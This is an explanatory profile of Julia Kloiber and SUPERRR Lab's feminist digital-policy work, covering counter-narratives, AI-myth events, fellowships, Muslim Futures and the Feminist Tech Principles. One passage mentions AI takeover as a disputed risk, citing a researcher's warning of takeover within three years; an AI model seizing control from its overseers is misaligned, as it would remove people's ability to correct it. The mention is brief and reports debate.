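# Julia Kloiber and SUPERRR Lab's participatory work on digital futures

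## Who Julia Kloiber is and why she wants positive visions of technology

Julia Kloiber is the co-founder and managing director of SUPERRR Lab, a feminist non-profit in Berlin that works on digital policy. She argues that civil society, meaning organisations and groups outside the state and business, puts most of its effort into warning against harmful technology and too little into describing the technology it would like to have. SUPERRR tries to correct this with fellowships, guidelines for making technology, and training for other organisations. Colleagues led much of this work, but Kloiber has argued for it in her own name since 2019.

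### Career and the founding of SUPERRR Lab

Kloiber came to digital policy through open data, which means publishing government data so that anyone can reuse it. In 2014 she co-founded Code for Germany, a network of volunteers who build software for public purposes. It grew to more than 1,000 people in 25 cities, according to *#rp23 keynote speaker Julia Kloiber* (2023) by re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. In 2016 she co-founded the Prototype Fund, Germany's first public fund for open-source software, which anyone may inspect and adapt. She was a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, in 2018 and 2019, according to Werkleitz's *Julia Kloiber*.

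Kloiber founded SUPERRR Lab in 2019 with Elisa Lindinger, who trained as a prehistoric archaeologist and later moved into data and open-source work. Both had worked for the Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaigns for open data. Lindinger told HackerNoon, a technology publication, that she sees openness as a tool, not a goal, and that no existing organisation gave the two of them room to pursue their ideas about a more equal society. The lab's stated purpose is to research, test and spread the means for a just digital transformation, according to its annual activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht für das Jahr 2025*. Kloiber told re:publica that feminism is essentially about breaking down power and redistributing it, so she uses the term to cover more than the position of women.

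Kloiber has also worked in the policy world that she criticises. The German parliament's inquiry commission on AI heard her as an expert on women and AI on 2 March 2020, as SUPERRR notes, and she co-wrote a study of recruiting algorithms for the federal government's third report on gender equality. She joined the advisory board for the German Digital Strategy in 2022, according to European Forum Alpbach's *Julia Kloiber*. She has advised the Digital Service, the federal government's software unit. Kloiber describes herself on her website as co-founder and managing director of SUPERRR, and she was hosting public events for the lab in 2026.

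### The argument for counter-narratives

The terms "speculative design" and "foresight" recur in Kloiber's work. Speculative design means making objects, images or stories from an imagined future so that people can discuss whether they want it. An example could be a letter from a benefits office in 2045, written by whatever system decides on claims by then. Foresight is the broader set of structured methods for exploring possible futures in order to decide what to do now, such as writing several contrasting scenarios. SUPERRR declared itself a foresight organisation for civil society in 2022.

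A counter-narrative is an account of where technology should go that challenges a dominant one. For SUPERRR, the dominant account comes from the technology industry. Katharina Mosene of the feminist network netzforma*, who has spoken at the lab's events, describes that account in *Wer schreibt die Zukunft?* ("Who writes the future?", 2025). Mosene argues that white men shaped the early internet and its standards, and that the visions of the future now coming out of Silicon Valley, such as Elon Musk's self-driving Teslas, follow the same pattern.

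Kloiber made an early version of her case in the opening letter of *Ding 2* (Rogers, Kloiber and Thorne, 2019), an issue of a magazine about the internet that she edited. She called the present "the golden age of pessimism" and asked why people find it easier to imagine the end of the world than a world they want. She wrote that she believed dystopian stories can become self-fulfilling prophecies and that exploring positive scenarios makes desirable futures more likely, but she gave no evidence for either claim.

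She made a fuller argument three years later, in a conversation that the openness advocates Open Future wrote up as *Developing, maintaining and caring for new structures* (2022). She argued that governments mostly talk about digital policy as a way to foster innovation, an aim based on a story about growth and wealth. Anyone who accepts that story will ask how fast a new technology can spread and what it will earn. SUPERRR treats digital transformation as a social issue first, so it asks who gains and who decides before it asks about speed.

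At re:publica, Kloiber gave an example of what the growth story leaves out. She had just been to an event on promoting innovation in Germany, where she heard a lot about innovation agencies and funding programmes but very little about housing, equal opportunities or the distribution of wealth. In response to complaints that Germans lack a start-up mentality and should learn to fail, she said that people can fail and try again only if they can afford it. As remedies, she named a redistribution of wealth, fairer education and a fairer division of care work, none of which is digital policy in the usual sense.

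In Kloiber's view, civil society does not offset the growth story because it is busy reacting to events. "We're very much stuck in the here and now," she told Open Future, with a billionaire's takeover of Twitter as the current hot topic. An organisation that responds to each such event lets others set its timetable, and can at best prevent a particular harm.

Kloiber sees a related weakness in regulation. She argues that even well-meant rules tend to treat harm as something that happens to individuals and respond with individual rights, which misses how power is distributed. Data-protection law, for instance, lets people refuse to hand over their data, but one person's refusal does not change the position of a company that everyone else depends on. This criticism applies more to data protection than to the European Union's newer platform laws. The Digital Markets Act restrains the largest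 platforms because of their hold over markets, and the Digital Services Act requires them to assess risks to society as a whole, including risks to elections. SUPERRR has contributed to a consultation on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act.

Kloiber concluded that civil society had to produce its own "bold visions" that people could rally behind. She added that existing companies might be unable to carry them out. She cited Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who tried to change a large technology company from within and then set up an organisation outside it. "Maybe we just need to start from scratch," Kloiber said, referring to new technology companies as well as new campaign groups. The lab had just published the Feminist Tech Principles, which were meant to give people building such organisations a shared framework.

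If the premises are right, nobody is telling a persuasive story about technology on the public's behalf, but it does not follow that a better story would change what governments and companies do. Kloiber needs the causal claim from 2019 to show that. The lab has since put this claim more strongly, in a review of the year with a section headed "What we cannot imagine cannot come into being" (SUPERRR, 2025). Taken literally, this is false, since technologies regularly have effects that nobody imagined. Kloiber needs only a weaker claim, which is plausible, that people seldom work together towards something they cannot describe.

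Her later statements make the same core argument in different contexts. In 2019 she was arguing against dystopias, and in 2022 against the story of growth. By 2023 she was focusing on money and working conditions. She told re:publica about a summit that SUPERRR had organised with the trade union ver.di and others for 50 content moderators, the workers who screen posts for social media companies. There they compared working conditions, which their employers' culture of secrecy had kept them from discussing. She also made the case in a German column for *MIT Technology Review*, headlined "Sagt die Apokalypse ab" ("Call off the apocalypse"). In late 2025 she criticised the marketing of AI.

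### The argument applied to AI

Kloiber made that last complaint in *Meet the residents*, an interview with Publix, the Berlin journalism centre where SUPERRR is based, about two weeks after an event the lab held in October 2025. She said that every day brought an invitation to a panel, a funding call or a column about AI, and that even civil society had begun to fear missing out. Meanwhile, she said, the shift to the right, monopolies and dependence on other people's infrastructure were getting less attention than they deserved. In the short term, SUPERRR wants people who can see through power structures in technical debates and who have a "well-trained imagination muscle", she said.

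Lindinger had already explained why SUPERRR uses AI only in very limited ways in "AI and Unlikelihood", a statement published in September 2025. HOLO's *Feminism Will Not Be Automated* (2025) quotes its argument that feminism is work on the world and on oneself, and that handing this work to AI is shirking responsibility. "Opting out is the first step of resistance," Lindinger wrote. In practice, the lab distinguishes between secondary and core tasks. Lindinger told HackerNoon that staff may use machine translation to get the gist of a text, but that the lab pays professionals for published translations, research and art. One reason is confidentiality, because partners entrust the lab with their data. Another is quality, because language models kept putting back terms that SUPERRR avoids, and correcting them took more work than hiring a skilled translator.

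SUPERRR would normally have kept such a policy internal. That December, it explained that it had published this one because other organisations were struggling with the same decision, and said it did not mean to criticise those who decide differently. Lindinger had hoped to state her view once and move on to other subjects, but the post spread widely on LinkedIn and brought her more conversations about AI.

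In January 2026 the lab held a public series of three evenings on the subject, "AI: Power, Myths, Misconceptions", with a public library in the Berlin district of Pankow. Kloiber, Lindinger and Mosene opened it. About 50 people came to the third evening, according to one speaker's newsletter, Distillations/Constellations' *AI myths and AI slop* (2026). The speakers limited their opening remarks to three minutes each and left the rest of the time to the audience. The newsletter's writer credits Kloiber with a format in which people felt free to say what they thought. One older man asked whether the problems under discussion were really "society problems" that no technology could solve, which is close to Kloiber's own starting point. The writer acknowledged that people who go out on a freezing evening to hear about AI myths are not a random sample. The lab went on to hold 14 such sessions across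 Berlin and collected eight myths in a booklet, SUPERRR's *Taking a Look at the most common AI myths & debunking them* (2026).

Much of what the lab says about AI concerns power, labour and the environment. Lindinger argues that promises about the future, such as a cure for cancer, distract from present harm, and that the industry depends on the largely unseen work of people who label data and moderate content. On energy, SUPERRR's *AI Myths*, a recap of the first evening, acknowledges that single models may become more efficient but argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, will send ever more data to ever more data centres. These claims depend on evidence about ownership, wages and electricity, not on how capable the models are.

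The lab's claims about what AI can do have held up less well. The same recap equates AI's understanding with that of a vacuum cleaner. The comparison is a fair warning against humanising software, but a poor guide to ability. By late 2026, AI models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

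SUPERRR also argues that a model trained on historical data reproduces the past "by definition" and so cannot predict the future. The claim about reproducing the past is partly true, since a system that learns from biased hiring decisions tends to repeat the bias. But it does not follow that a model cannot predict the future, because human forecasters learn from the past too. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported the following month in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Models have also kept improving despite the flood of low-quality AI text that, according to the recap, will spoil future training data.

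Two further claims need qualifying. In *AI*, its recap of the third evening, SUPERRR repeats an MIT Media Lab finding that 95% of organisations saw no measurable return on their investment in generative AI. HackerNoon reports criticism that this 2025 study had a flawed method and looked only at trial projects, which rarely pay off at once. The booklet lists "AI will become our overlord" as a myth, but AI researchers disagree about that risk. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to *Forbes Australia*.

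In its recap, SUPERRR grants that purpose-built systems are useful for quick translation, accessibility and some programming. Its political case does not depend on AI being weak. The case would be safer if SUPERRR acknowledged more uses, because the more these systems can do, the more it matters who owns them and who decides what they are for.

### Visions without power

The strongest objection to Kloiber's programme draws on her own statement at re:publica that "whoever has money has power." If so, the industry's story prevails because the industry can pay for data centres, lobbyists and advertising, and a more attractive story from a small non-profit will not change that. Digital-rights groups also have few staff, and imagining a better internet takes time away from reading draft laws and preparing complaints. A court ruling or a deleted clause protects people now, even if preventing harm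 may look unambitious.

Kloiber has welcomed a trend of civil society creating visions "alongside" its watchdog and education work, and SUPERRR Lab's own programme fits that description. The lab says that in 2025 it co-wrote a position paper on age verification, supported protests by TikTok's content moderators and brought together supply chain specialists to see whether rules from the clothing industry could work for data labour. It lists "narrative building" as one of four areas of work, next to policy, research and networks, and says that this work feeds its policy ideas. This answers the charge that the lab has abandoned urgent work, but not the question of how a small organisation should divide its time between that work and creating visions.

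Her answer about power is less complete. Kloiber expects visions to bring people together rather than persuade the powerful, and she wants new organisations to give the people who come together some resources of their own. Her career lends this some support, because the Prototype Fund turned an idea about public-interest software into public money for the people who write it. The moderators' summit is weaker evidence. It led to a manifesto with demands to companies and politicians, but it used the methods of a trade union, and nothing in her account suggests that a vision of the future brought the moderators there.

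SUPERRR wrote at the end of 2025 that its work can feel like running in a hamster wheel, and asked what a small feminist organisation can achieve against such powerful forces. It answered that real change often takes a generation or more, a lesson it credited to the data workers it collaborates with, who say they are working for those who come after them. That may well be true of social movements, but it means that a funder who wants to know within five years whether the visions are working will have to look for smaller signs.

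## Fellowships that pay people to develop alternative digital futures

Most activists and artists can't earn a living by describing a better future for technology. In November 2020, SUPERRR Lab and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation that co-owns the Bertelsmann media group, offered to pay people for the time this takes through a fellowship called The New New. SUPERRR has since run a second fellowship with another foundation, and its team has supported Muslim Futures, a project in which Muslim artists and writers imagine the future from their own perspective.

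### How The New New chose and supported its fellows

The programme applied the argument for counter-narratives to European policy. The Bertelsmann Stiftung wrote in the call for applications that Europe wanted neither American "radical capitalism" nor Chinese surveillance, but had no concrete vision of its own. The organisers asked which visions should guide people's lives, what part digital innovation should play in them, and how algorithms and AI could foster inclusion, diversity and cohesion.

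Kloiber was more specific in her own statement in the call, saying that visions did exist but that decision-makers, civil society and artists had too little targeted exchange about them. Two years later her diagnosis was harsher, and she described civil society as stuck in the here and now. Her earlier statement also suggests a different remedy, since people who already have a vision need access to decision-makers at least as much as a stipend.

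Applicants only had to answer some questions about their vision and project. They didn't need a full proposal or budget, and the organisers told them not to worry about polished English. About 300 applications arrived from more than 30 countries in six weeks. An eight-member advisory board chose among them, considering each project's digital relevance and its connection to diversity and inclusion. The board included the disability activist Raúl Krauthausen, Joana Varon of the feminist organisation Coding Rights, and Stephen Cave, who directs a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence.

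The organisers planned six places but doubled the number because so many applications were good, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Digital future for everyone*. Even so, only about one application in 25 succeeded. The 12 chosen projects involved 24 people in Germany, the UK, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Romania and Switzerland.

The amount they received is less clear. According to the foundation's announcement, each fellow would get €1,000 a month for six months, whereas reframe[Tech]'s *The New New* (2021), published on the foundation's website about algorithms, gives the same sum for each project. The total is either €144,000 or €72,000, and a member of a two-person team got either €6,000 or €3,000. The original call offered each fellow about €6,000, which makes the higher figure more likely. Either way, the stipend paid for some free time but did not replace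 a salary.

The fellows also received coaching, met online every month and chose the themes of three public workshops: safer spaces, decoloniality and thinking about futures. The Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, and the Allianz Kulturstiftung, the cultural foundation of the insurer Allianz, supported the programme as partners.

### What the fellows made

One team worked on AI voice assistants that would not reinforce stereotypes. The organisers thought Alexa, Cortana and Siri did. All three launched in the United States with female-sounding voices, and critics argue that a female-sounding assistant that takes orders at any hour teaches people to expect the same of women. A synthetic voice need not sound like a man or a woman, so designers can avoid that association. The foundation's reports explain the aim but describe no finished assistant.

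The work of Chayn Italia, a group that helps people escape domestic violence, is easier to follow. Its online platform predates the fellowship, having existed since March 2016 according to the Italian trade union FISAC CGIL. The group's fellowship project dealt with abuse through technology, such as a partner reading someone's messages or tracking their phone. In *Help domestic abuse survivors in Italy with tech*, a May 2021 report to donors, the team announced a rebuilt website for survivors and a new online course, Radia, which trains the staff of women's aid centres to recognise this kind of abuse and support the women who face it. A second round followed in 2022 with money from another funder, the Alliance for Gender Equality in Europe, and Chayn Italia reported a very long waiting list. Radia met a need, but the team had been preparing it since 2020 and the fellowship was only one of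 several sources of help.

Karla Zavala Barreda and Adriaan Odendaal, who run a design studio called internet teapot, used their fellowship to make a board game with members of the public. In "Algorithms of Late Capitalism", the players are cyborgs in a society where a "Sentient Machine Cult" governs through rigid data structures and opaque algorithms. The official rules push the players ever further to the margins. Players can compete to conform to those rules or work together to introduce new rules and new ways of winning. Zavala Barreda and Odendaal explain in *Algorithms of Late-Capitalism* that participants in a series of workshops contributed the ideas for the story and rules. The designers later ran the game at a conference in Aachen and released a free version to print at home. They hope that schools, universities and even policymakers will use it to start conversations.

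The designers see the workshops as a model for designing technology. In *Towards the Technological Pluriverse*, a blog post for a Berlin research institute, Odendaal and Zavala Barreda argue that people who live with AI systems should help design them. They borrow the word "pluriverse" from the anthropologist Arturo Escobar, who wants design to make room for many ways of living instead of one universal standard. The comparison between a game and an AI system is limited. Players can rewrite a board game's rules and see what happens, but a modern AI model's behaviour comes from training on vast amounts of data, and nobody can correct it line by line. The public could still help decide what a system is for, what data it learns from and whether a city should use it at all.

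Other fellows built a feminist online radio station and a portal for data on medical conditions that are poorly documented in underrepresented groups. Makan Fofana and Hugo Pilate worked on La Banlieue du Turfu, whose name combines the French word for a suburb with slang for "future". They imagine the suburbs as places of abundance, although suburbs tend to be treated as a problem in French debate. Fofana, who comes from a Paris suburb, later became one of the first fellows of the Allianz Foundation.

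SUPERRR and the Bertelsmann Stiftung continued to support four of the 12 projects for five months in 2022: the board game, Chayn, La Banlieue du Turfu and Beyond the Green, a project about the effects of large infrastructure schemes. Nushin Yazdani, who had sat on the advisory board, and the foundation's Markus Overdiek wrote in reframe[Tech]'s *Building capacities* (2022) that the teams mostly wanted help with things that urgent deadlines had pushed aside, such as planning, strategy and finding funders. Yazdani and Overdiek also found that many young organisations do not prioritise contact with politicians, and that some fellows became interested in it only during this extra support. In 2020, Kloiber had named the lack of exchange with decision-makers as the main problem. By July 2022 the organisers were still considering how to bring the two sides together as equals.

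### The closing event and the magazine

The first round ended on 7 October 2021 with an online event, "10 Propositions for Claiming Better Futures". Fellows and other experts each had three minutes to present a proposal. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The New New*, their subjects ranged from the public's lack of awareness of automated decisions to unequal access to infrastructure.

The organisers also presented *Correspondences from the Edges* (2021), an issue of DING magazine that Kloiber edited with Katherine Waters. Fellows wrote about half of it, in languages including English, Greek, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The editors opened with Fedora, a city invented by the novelist Italo Calvino. A building in Fedora holds glass globes, each containing a model of the city as somebody once wanted it to be. While each person built their model, the real city changed, and what had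 been a possible future became a toy. Waters and Kloiber read this as a warning that visions without action cannot make a better future. That is also the most obvious objection to paying fellows to develop visions.

Some contributors wrote about projects they had already carried out. The artists Tega Brain and Sam Lavigne described a program of 100 bots that looked for news articles about climate change and clicked on every advertisement beside them, so that publishers would earn more from covering the subject. In ten days the bots visited about 2.3 million articles and clicked on 6.2 million advertisements. Advertisers would call this fraud, and the artists meant it partly to expose how clicks determine the value of news. Tinashe Mushakavanhu wrote about Reading Zimbabwe, an online index of books about the country. Books in Shona and Ndebele often have no description or cover image online,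 so people searching the internet are less likely to learn that they exist.

Kyriaki Goni, one of the fellows, contributed a poem in which the fossil of a dwarf elephant from the Greek island of Tilos and an AI system tell a story together. Volcanoes break up the land, the elephants shrink to survive on the islands that remain, and the survivors learn that any group without connections to others will die. Goni had begun the work for another European programme in 2018. The poem is a counter-narrative because her idea of a network has little to do with speed or profit, but it contains no proposal that an engineer or a politician could adopt.

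Camila Nobrega, the Brazilian journalist behind Beyond the Green, questioned the fellowship's own vocabulary in her essay. Seeing invitations all over Berlin to speculate about the future, she asked who had the privilege of doing so while people in other parts of the world were still waiting for a Covid vaccine. She was also uneasy that these discussions kept citing the same few authors and took place mostly in rich countries. One of her examples is an aloe leaf. Her grandmother, who came from a farming family in the state of Minas Gerais, taught her that aloe helps wounds heal. As an adult, she saw a large aloe plantation in the west of Rio de Janeiro, where, by her account, the authorities had removed 100,000 people to make way for the World Cup and the Olympics. She later found aloe on sale in an organic supermarket in Berlin as the "future of medicine".

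She argues that something can look like the future to one group only because another group's past has been ignored or destroyed. If she is right, a fellowship that asks for new visions may overlook people who want to keep what they have. The organisers did at least fund and print this criticism, and Beyond the Green was among the four projects they continued to support. Nobrega was still investigating large infrastructure schemes in 2023, as a fellow of the Green Web Foundation.

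### The organisers' lessons and the power of funders

In February 2022 Kloiber published five lessons for other funders on reframe[Tech], together with Overdiek, Julia Gundlach and Ouassima Laabich-Mansour. The four organisers considered a strong selection process the most important factor in a programme's success. They recommended writing the call in simple language, stating the expected workload and accepting existing projects. They also urged funders to stay flexible. The New New's fellows had wanted more contact with each other than the organisers expected, and they particularly valued coaching that they chose themselves and the programme paid for.

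Their third lesson was to help fellows form a community, because fellows are experts who can learn from one another. The fourth was to treat a fellowship as one stage in an activist's work and to discuss early on how the project will continue after the funding ends. The last was that funders have an "unequal power relationship" with fellows and should keep reflecting on it and try to reduce it. They observed that many projects change substantially to suit their funders. Their answer was to announce the theme and framework in advance and let the fellows decide on the details.

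This may well have reduced interference during the six months, but funders exert much of their influence before a fellowship starts. The foundation and SUPERRR chose the theme, the criteria and the board. Applicants who know the criteria can adapt their projects to them before anyone asks for a change, and announcing the framework clearly makes that easier. The organisers also decided which four teams would get more help afterwards. The fellows had a real say in the workshops and coaching, but not in any of these decisions. Some foundations let the people they fund help decide who receives grants, which would have addressed the problem more directly.

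There is little independent evidence of how the fellows saw the fellowship. The lessons are the organisers' own findings, and the four writers neither quote fellows nor cite a survey of them. Fellows who hoped for another grant also had a reason not to complain. Kloiber's later remark about money and power applies to sympathetic funders too.

### The Risktakers Fellowship

SUPERRR used the model again in the Risktakers Fellowship, which it ran with the Allianz Foundation. According to the foundation's *Risktakers Fellowship Call*, applications were open from 6 December 2022 to 15 January 2023, and the eight-month fellowship ran from March to October 2023, ending with a gathering in Berlin. This is why some accounts date the programme to December 2022 and others to 2023.

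The ten fellows each received €10,000, or €1,250 a month, which was more than the fellows of The New New received, however the earlier figures are interpreted. A larger stipend leaves a fellow less dependent on other work. They could also claim up to €2,000 for costs and had another €500 for "Community Flash Grants". The programme was open to adults living in Europe or the Mediterranean region, and it again accepted artworks and campaigns as well as digital tools. This time the organisers invited individuals instead of teams. They still set the theme, this time asking for ideas that would create hope and resilience in the face of several crises at once.

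### Muslim Futures

Muslim Futures lets one community choose more of its own questions. DING Magazine credits Laabich-Mansour, who also publishes as Ouassima Laabich, as the project's initiator, alongside the SUPERRR team. A January 2024 exhibition at the Berlin arts venue ACUD showed installations and other work by nine artists. Laabich was one of its two curators, and the Federal Agency for Civic Education paid for it, according to ACUD MACHT NEU's *Muslim Futures*.

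The project then became the subject of DING's eighth issue, which SUPERRR Lab's *Muslim Futures* describes as an archive, an invitation and a manifesto. Ziauddin Sardar, a British-Pakistani scholar who studies how people think about the future, wrote the foreword. "On Beginnings", an essay published that April (DING Magazine, 2025), explains why Muslims in the West might need such a project. Other people constantly expect them to condemn terrorism, explain women's rights or prove that they are "good" Muslims. Someone who spends most of their energy on defence has little left for imagination. The essay asks what would happen if Muslims stopped responding to these demands and started asking their own questions, about matters such as food, climate change, digital warfare and access to healthcare.

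This resembles Kloiber's complaint that civil society only reacts, but the writer adds a religious idea of imagination. In the Islamic tradition the essay describes, imagination is a place between the material and spiritual worlds, which people enter when they dream, for example, whereas in the secular view it belongs to an individual mind. According to the essay, only God creates from nothing, while humans rearrange what they have encountered, as when someone gives a lizard the wings of a bird and calls it a dragon. The future belongs to what Islam calls the Unseen, so nobody can own it or fully predict it. People are stewards of the earth and should seek knowledge to take better care of it, not to dominate others.

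An engineer could conclude from this that a system maximising control over its users would be wrong even if it worked perfectly, and that a company promising to create a new world would be claiming a power people do not have. The writer does not go that far or describe any particular technology or institution, and explains the starting point more precisely than the goal.

The essay also tests how plural SUPERRR's futures can be. The writer observes that even decolonial thought, which tries to include knowledge from outside Europe, remains largely secular. A future based on belief in God will sometimes conflict with one based on feminist theory, and the essay offers no way to resolve this. Many Muslims are feminists and would reject the idea that they must choose, but a law or public service that affects everyone would still need terms that believers and non-believers can both accept.

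## The Feminist Tech Principles and the workshops built on them

In 2022, two years before the Muslim Futures exhibition, SUPERRR and its collaborators wrote the Feminist Tech Principles, 12 guidelines for making technology and technology policy. They tried to set out terms that many different people could share. Kloiber had asked civil society for positive visions, and the group wrote its own as demands that readers can accept or reject individually.

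### How SUPERRR drafted the principles

Kloiber, Lindinger, Nushin Yazdani and Ouassima Laabich-Mansour of SUPERRR worked with 24 outside contributors, whose biographies appear in SUPERRR Lab's *The Contributors*. They included Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament; Nighat Dad, who runs a digital rights group in Lahore and sat on the board that reviews Facebook's moderation decisions; and Sarah Chander, who worked for European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. Others were designers, artists, lawyers and researchers. Camila Nobrega and Elena Silvestrini, a co-founder of Chayn Italia, had been fellows of The New New. The Robert Bosch Foundation supported the project.

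Contributors explained why a principle was necessary and named people or organisations that already practised it. SUPERRR Lab ordered the principles using a framework from Valerie Hannon, who argues that education should help people thrive on four levels: global, societal, interpersonal and within the self. The lab put each principle on the level where it expected the principle to have the strongest effect, which gave three global principles, five societal ones and two on each of the other levels. It considers the levels interdependent. A phone, for example, raises a global issue through the metals in its battery and an interpersonal one if a partner tracks it.

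SUPERRR labelled the text "Iteration 1", invited comments and acknowledged that a particular group of people, with their own privileges, had written it. This caveat is fair, because many of the contributors lived in Berlin and none of their biographies mentions current work as a courier, miner or data labeller, although one principle is about these workers.

### What SUPERRR demands

SUPERRR wants companies to show the labour and raw materials behind their products, end exploitative conditions and share profits fairly along the supply chain. In *Equity and visibility along the supply chain*, the lawyer Carolina Reis points out that gig workers often have no minimum wage, paid holidays or protection against dismissal. "Ghost work", the piecework people do to improve platforms and automated systems, is even less visible to customers. Her example of good practice is Fairwork, an Oxford project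 that scores platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A city could consult these scores before hiring a delivery firm. Sharing profits would be much harder, because there is no agreed formula for how much of a phone's profit should go to the person who mined its cobalt.

The maintenance principle is a criticism of short innovation cycles. In *Sustain, maintain and share*, Fieke Jansen and Thorne argue that the whole internet rests on open-source tools, and ask who profits from the unseen work of repairing them. In December 2021, for example, a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool maintained by a handful of volunteers, exposed a large share of the world's business software to attack. SUPERRR wants public funders to value maintenance at least as much as innovation. For household electronics, the model is London's Restart Project, which holds parties where people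 teach each other to repair toasters and phones.

The most radical demand is for red lines. Sarah Chander, in *No to progress at any cost*, wants a right to "review, revoke and refuse" technology. She argues that technology for policing, mass surveillance and border enforcement inherently harms marginalised people, because it serves institutions that already harm them. On this view, a more accurate facial recognition system is no improvement. Someone who thinks the police are legitimate but prone to abuse will reject her premise and ask for warrants, accuracy tests and judicial review instead. The principle is milder. SUPERRR calls for red lines, more research and procedures for a veto, but doesn't list the technologies to ban or say who would hold the veto. The European Union has since banned some uses of AI, including social scoring, in its AI Act of 2024, but the Act lets the police use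 live facial recognition in certain serious cases, which Chander's argument would rule out.

SUPERRR Lab's *The Feminist Tech Principles, Iteration 1* calls for "Building *with* marginalized people, not *for* them" at every stage of design and policy, so participation should begin much earlier than it usually does. Kloiber told Open Future that people designing web pages too often reduce accessibility to a list of boxes to tick. Blind people who test a finished tax website can report an unlabelled button, but by then they have no say in whether the tax office closes its counter.

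SUPERRR wants everyone to decide how, for what purposes and for how long others may use data about them. It also warns, in its principle on consent, against making individuals responsible for every decision. These aims are compatible only if someone else, such as a legislature or a designer, settles most of the questions in advance.

### From the consent principle to a law

Silvestrini made the case for this principle in *Design for informed consent*, written with Naomi Alexander Naidoo of Chayn, a non-profit that supports survivors of gender-based violence. Consent must be voluntary, informed and reversible. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires consent to be free, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give, so the principle's wording adds little to European law. Silvestrini and Naidoo object to how companies obtain consent in practice, demanding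 it in exchange for vital services and rarely explaining it clearly. The Internet Democracy Project likewise accuses data protection regimes of paying lip service to such conditions, and describes consent as a process in which each side can help set the terms.

An app for booking doctor's appointments illustrates the difference. If consent is voluntary, a patient who refuses advertising trackers can still book, and somebody without a smartphone can phone the surgery. If consent is informed, the app explains in plain words what data it needs when it needs it. If consent is reversible, one button withdraws the permission, and the company passes the request on to every firm that received the data. Honouring that request becomes difficult once a firm has trained an AI model on the records, because deleting a record doesn't delete what the model learned from it. A cautious law would therefore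 require separate permission before any training.

All this still leaves the patient to read and decide. Yazdani told Hannah Scott, in *Nushin Yazdani on Visionary Fiction, Intersectional Feminism, and Alternative Frameworks*, that cookie banners suggest a choice but their design coerces people, and that this won't change without solid regulation. Carmi (2021), in *A feminist Critique to digital consent*, goes further, arguing that consent serves to legalise the advertising industry's trade in personal data. If she is right, a clearer consent box would make that trade look more respectable without changing it.

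To spare individuals some of these decisions, a law has to settle them before anyone opens the app. It could forbid the sale of appointment data, so that no patient has to refuse it. It could make the most private setting the default and require every app to respect a refusal recorded once on a person's phone. It could also let patients' associations sue for everyone affected, as EU law already does in some cases, since few people will go to court over one booking. This would answer Kloiber's complaint that individual rights do not change who holds power.

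Designers can help by collecting less data. Simply Secure's *The Limits to Digital Consent* includes storage on the user's own device among its remedies. A company that never receives the data can't pass it on, so it doesn't need permission to do so. Collecting less also protects people who were never asked for consent, such as the friends whose phone numbers are shared when a user uploads an address book.

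Even this stronger form of consent has limits. Silvestrini and Naidoo recommend five criteria that the Consentful Tech Project adapted from guidance on sexual consent: freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Tax offices can't rely on enthusiastic consent, because they would miss a lot of fraud if they used only the data people volunteered. For such tasks, public bodies need a legal duty and independent oversight, not a pretence of consent. A ban on selling data would also reduce some free services' income. But a patient might still gladly give their records to cancer research, and could give that request more attention if they received fewer trivial ones.

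When SUPERRR lobbied governments, it concentrated on procedure. *Future-proofing the Digital Transformation* (2023), its submission to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, calls for assessments of risks to society, foresight methods and the early involvement of civil society. None of its four recommendations is about consent. An appendix replaces the four levels with three (global, social and systemic). The systemic level concerns the power of courts and the executive. This division suits a government better than a chapter on the self would, but it leaves out the scale on which Silvestrini works, where a husband may be misusing the data.

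### The card deck, the essays and the Papaya Republic

The lab also wanted people without a professional interest in digital policy to discuss the principles. SUPERRR Lab's *The Feminist Tech Card Deck* is free to print at home. Each card has a quotation and questions connected to the principles, and codes on the deck lead to further information and examples. Players draw a card and share their answers, but one person can also use the deck. Six essays complement the deck with stories about fairer technological futures. According to SUPERRR Lab's *Towards a Feminist Tech Policy* (2022), the essays are meant to make selected principles more tangible. Yazdani described the task as imagining what life could be like with some of the principles in practice.

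Kloiber and her colleague Quincey Stumptner used the deck at the AI Anarchies Autumn School, which took place at Berlin's Akademie der Künste from 13 to 20 October 2022, according to Junge Akademie's *AI Anarchies* (2022). The account in HOLO's *Feminist Tech Futures* makes it possible to reconstruct the workshop. Participants split into four groups and did three exercises:

- They drew a card and discussed its question in relation to a principle of their choice.
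- Each person wrote down one value for the future and interviewed the others about its importance, while they all made friendship bracelets for each other.
- They picked one value and one principle and built a future scenario around them.

The values included doubt, adaptability, freedom of movement, sustainability over growth and "everything for everyone". One group discussed repair and products designed to wear out, and concluded that the production process, more than the product, should become sustainable. The finished scenarios featured people living in biospheres, decentralised communities and radical transparency.

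The fourth scenario was the Papaya Republic, set in Colombia in the year 3000. The economy no longer aims to grow. Everyone wants papayas, but people receive only as many as the land can sustainably supply. Europe is doing reparations work. Citizens may take one long-distance flight every five years, and many spend it on a "papaya pilgrimage". The name is a reply to "banana republic", an old insult for countries where foreign fruit companies dominated politics. The phrase is especially pointed in Colombia, where the army shot striking workers of the American-owned United Fruit Company in 1928.

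The scenario puts sustainability and equal access ahead of growth. Foreigners used to set the terms on which fruit left Colombia, but in the scenario they have to travel there and wait their turn. The scenario also shows where the participants' values conflict. Allowing one flight every five years severely limits freedom of movement, especially for someone whose parents live on another continent. The trip also makes little environmental sense, since a long-haul flight emits far more carbon than shipping a crate of fruit by sea.

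The flight allowance is a realistic policy option, unlike the papaya ration. Governments that want people to fly less can tax frequent flyers or give everybody an equal allowance. A tax raises money but lets the rich keep flying. An allowance treats people equally, but governments would need to make rules for emergencies and divided families, decide whether people may sell their share, and keep a register of who has flown where. Nobody could fly without being in the register, so consent could not protect people, and the law would have to limit what the register contains and who may see it.

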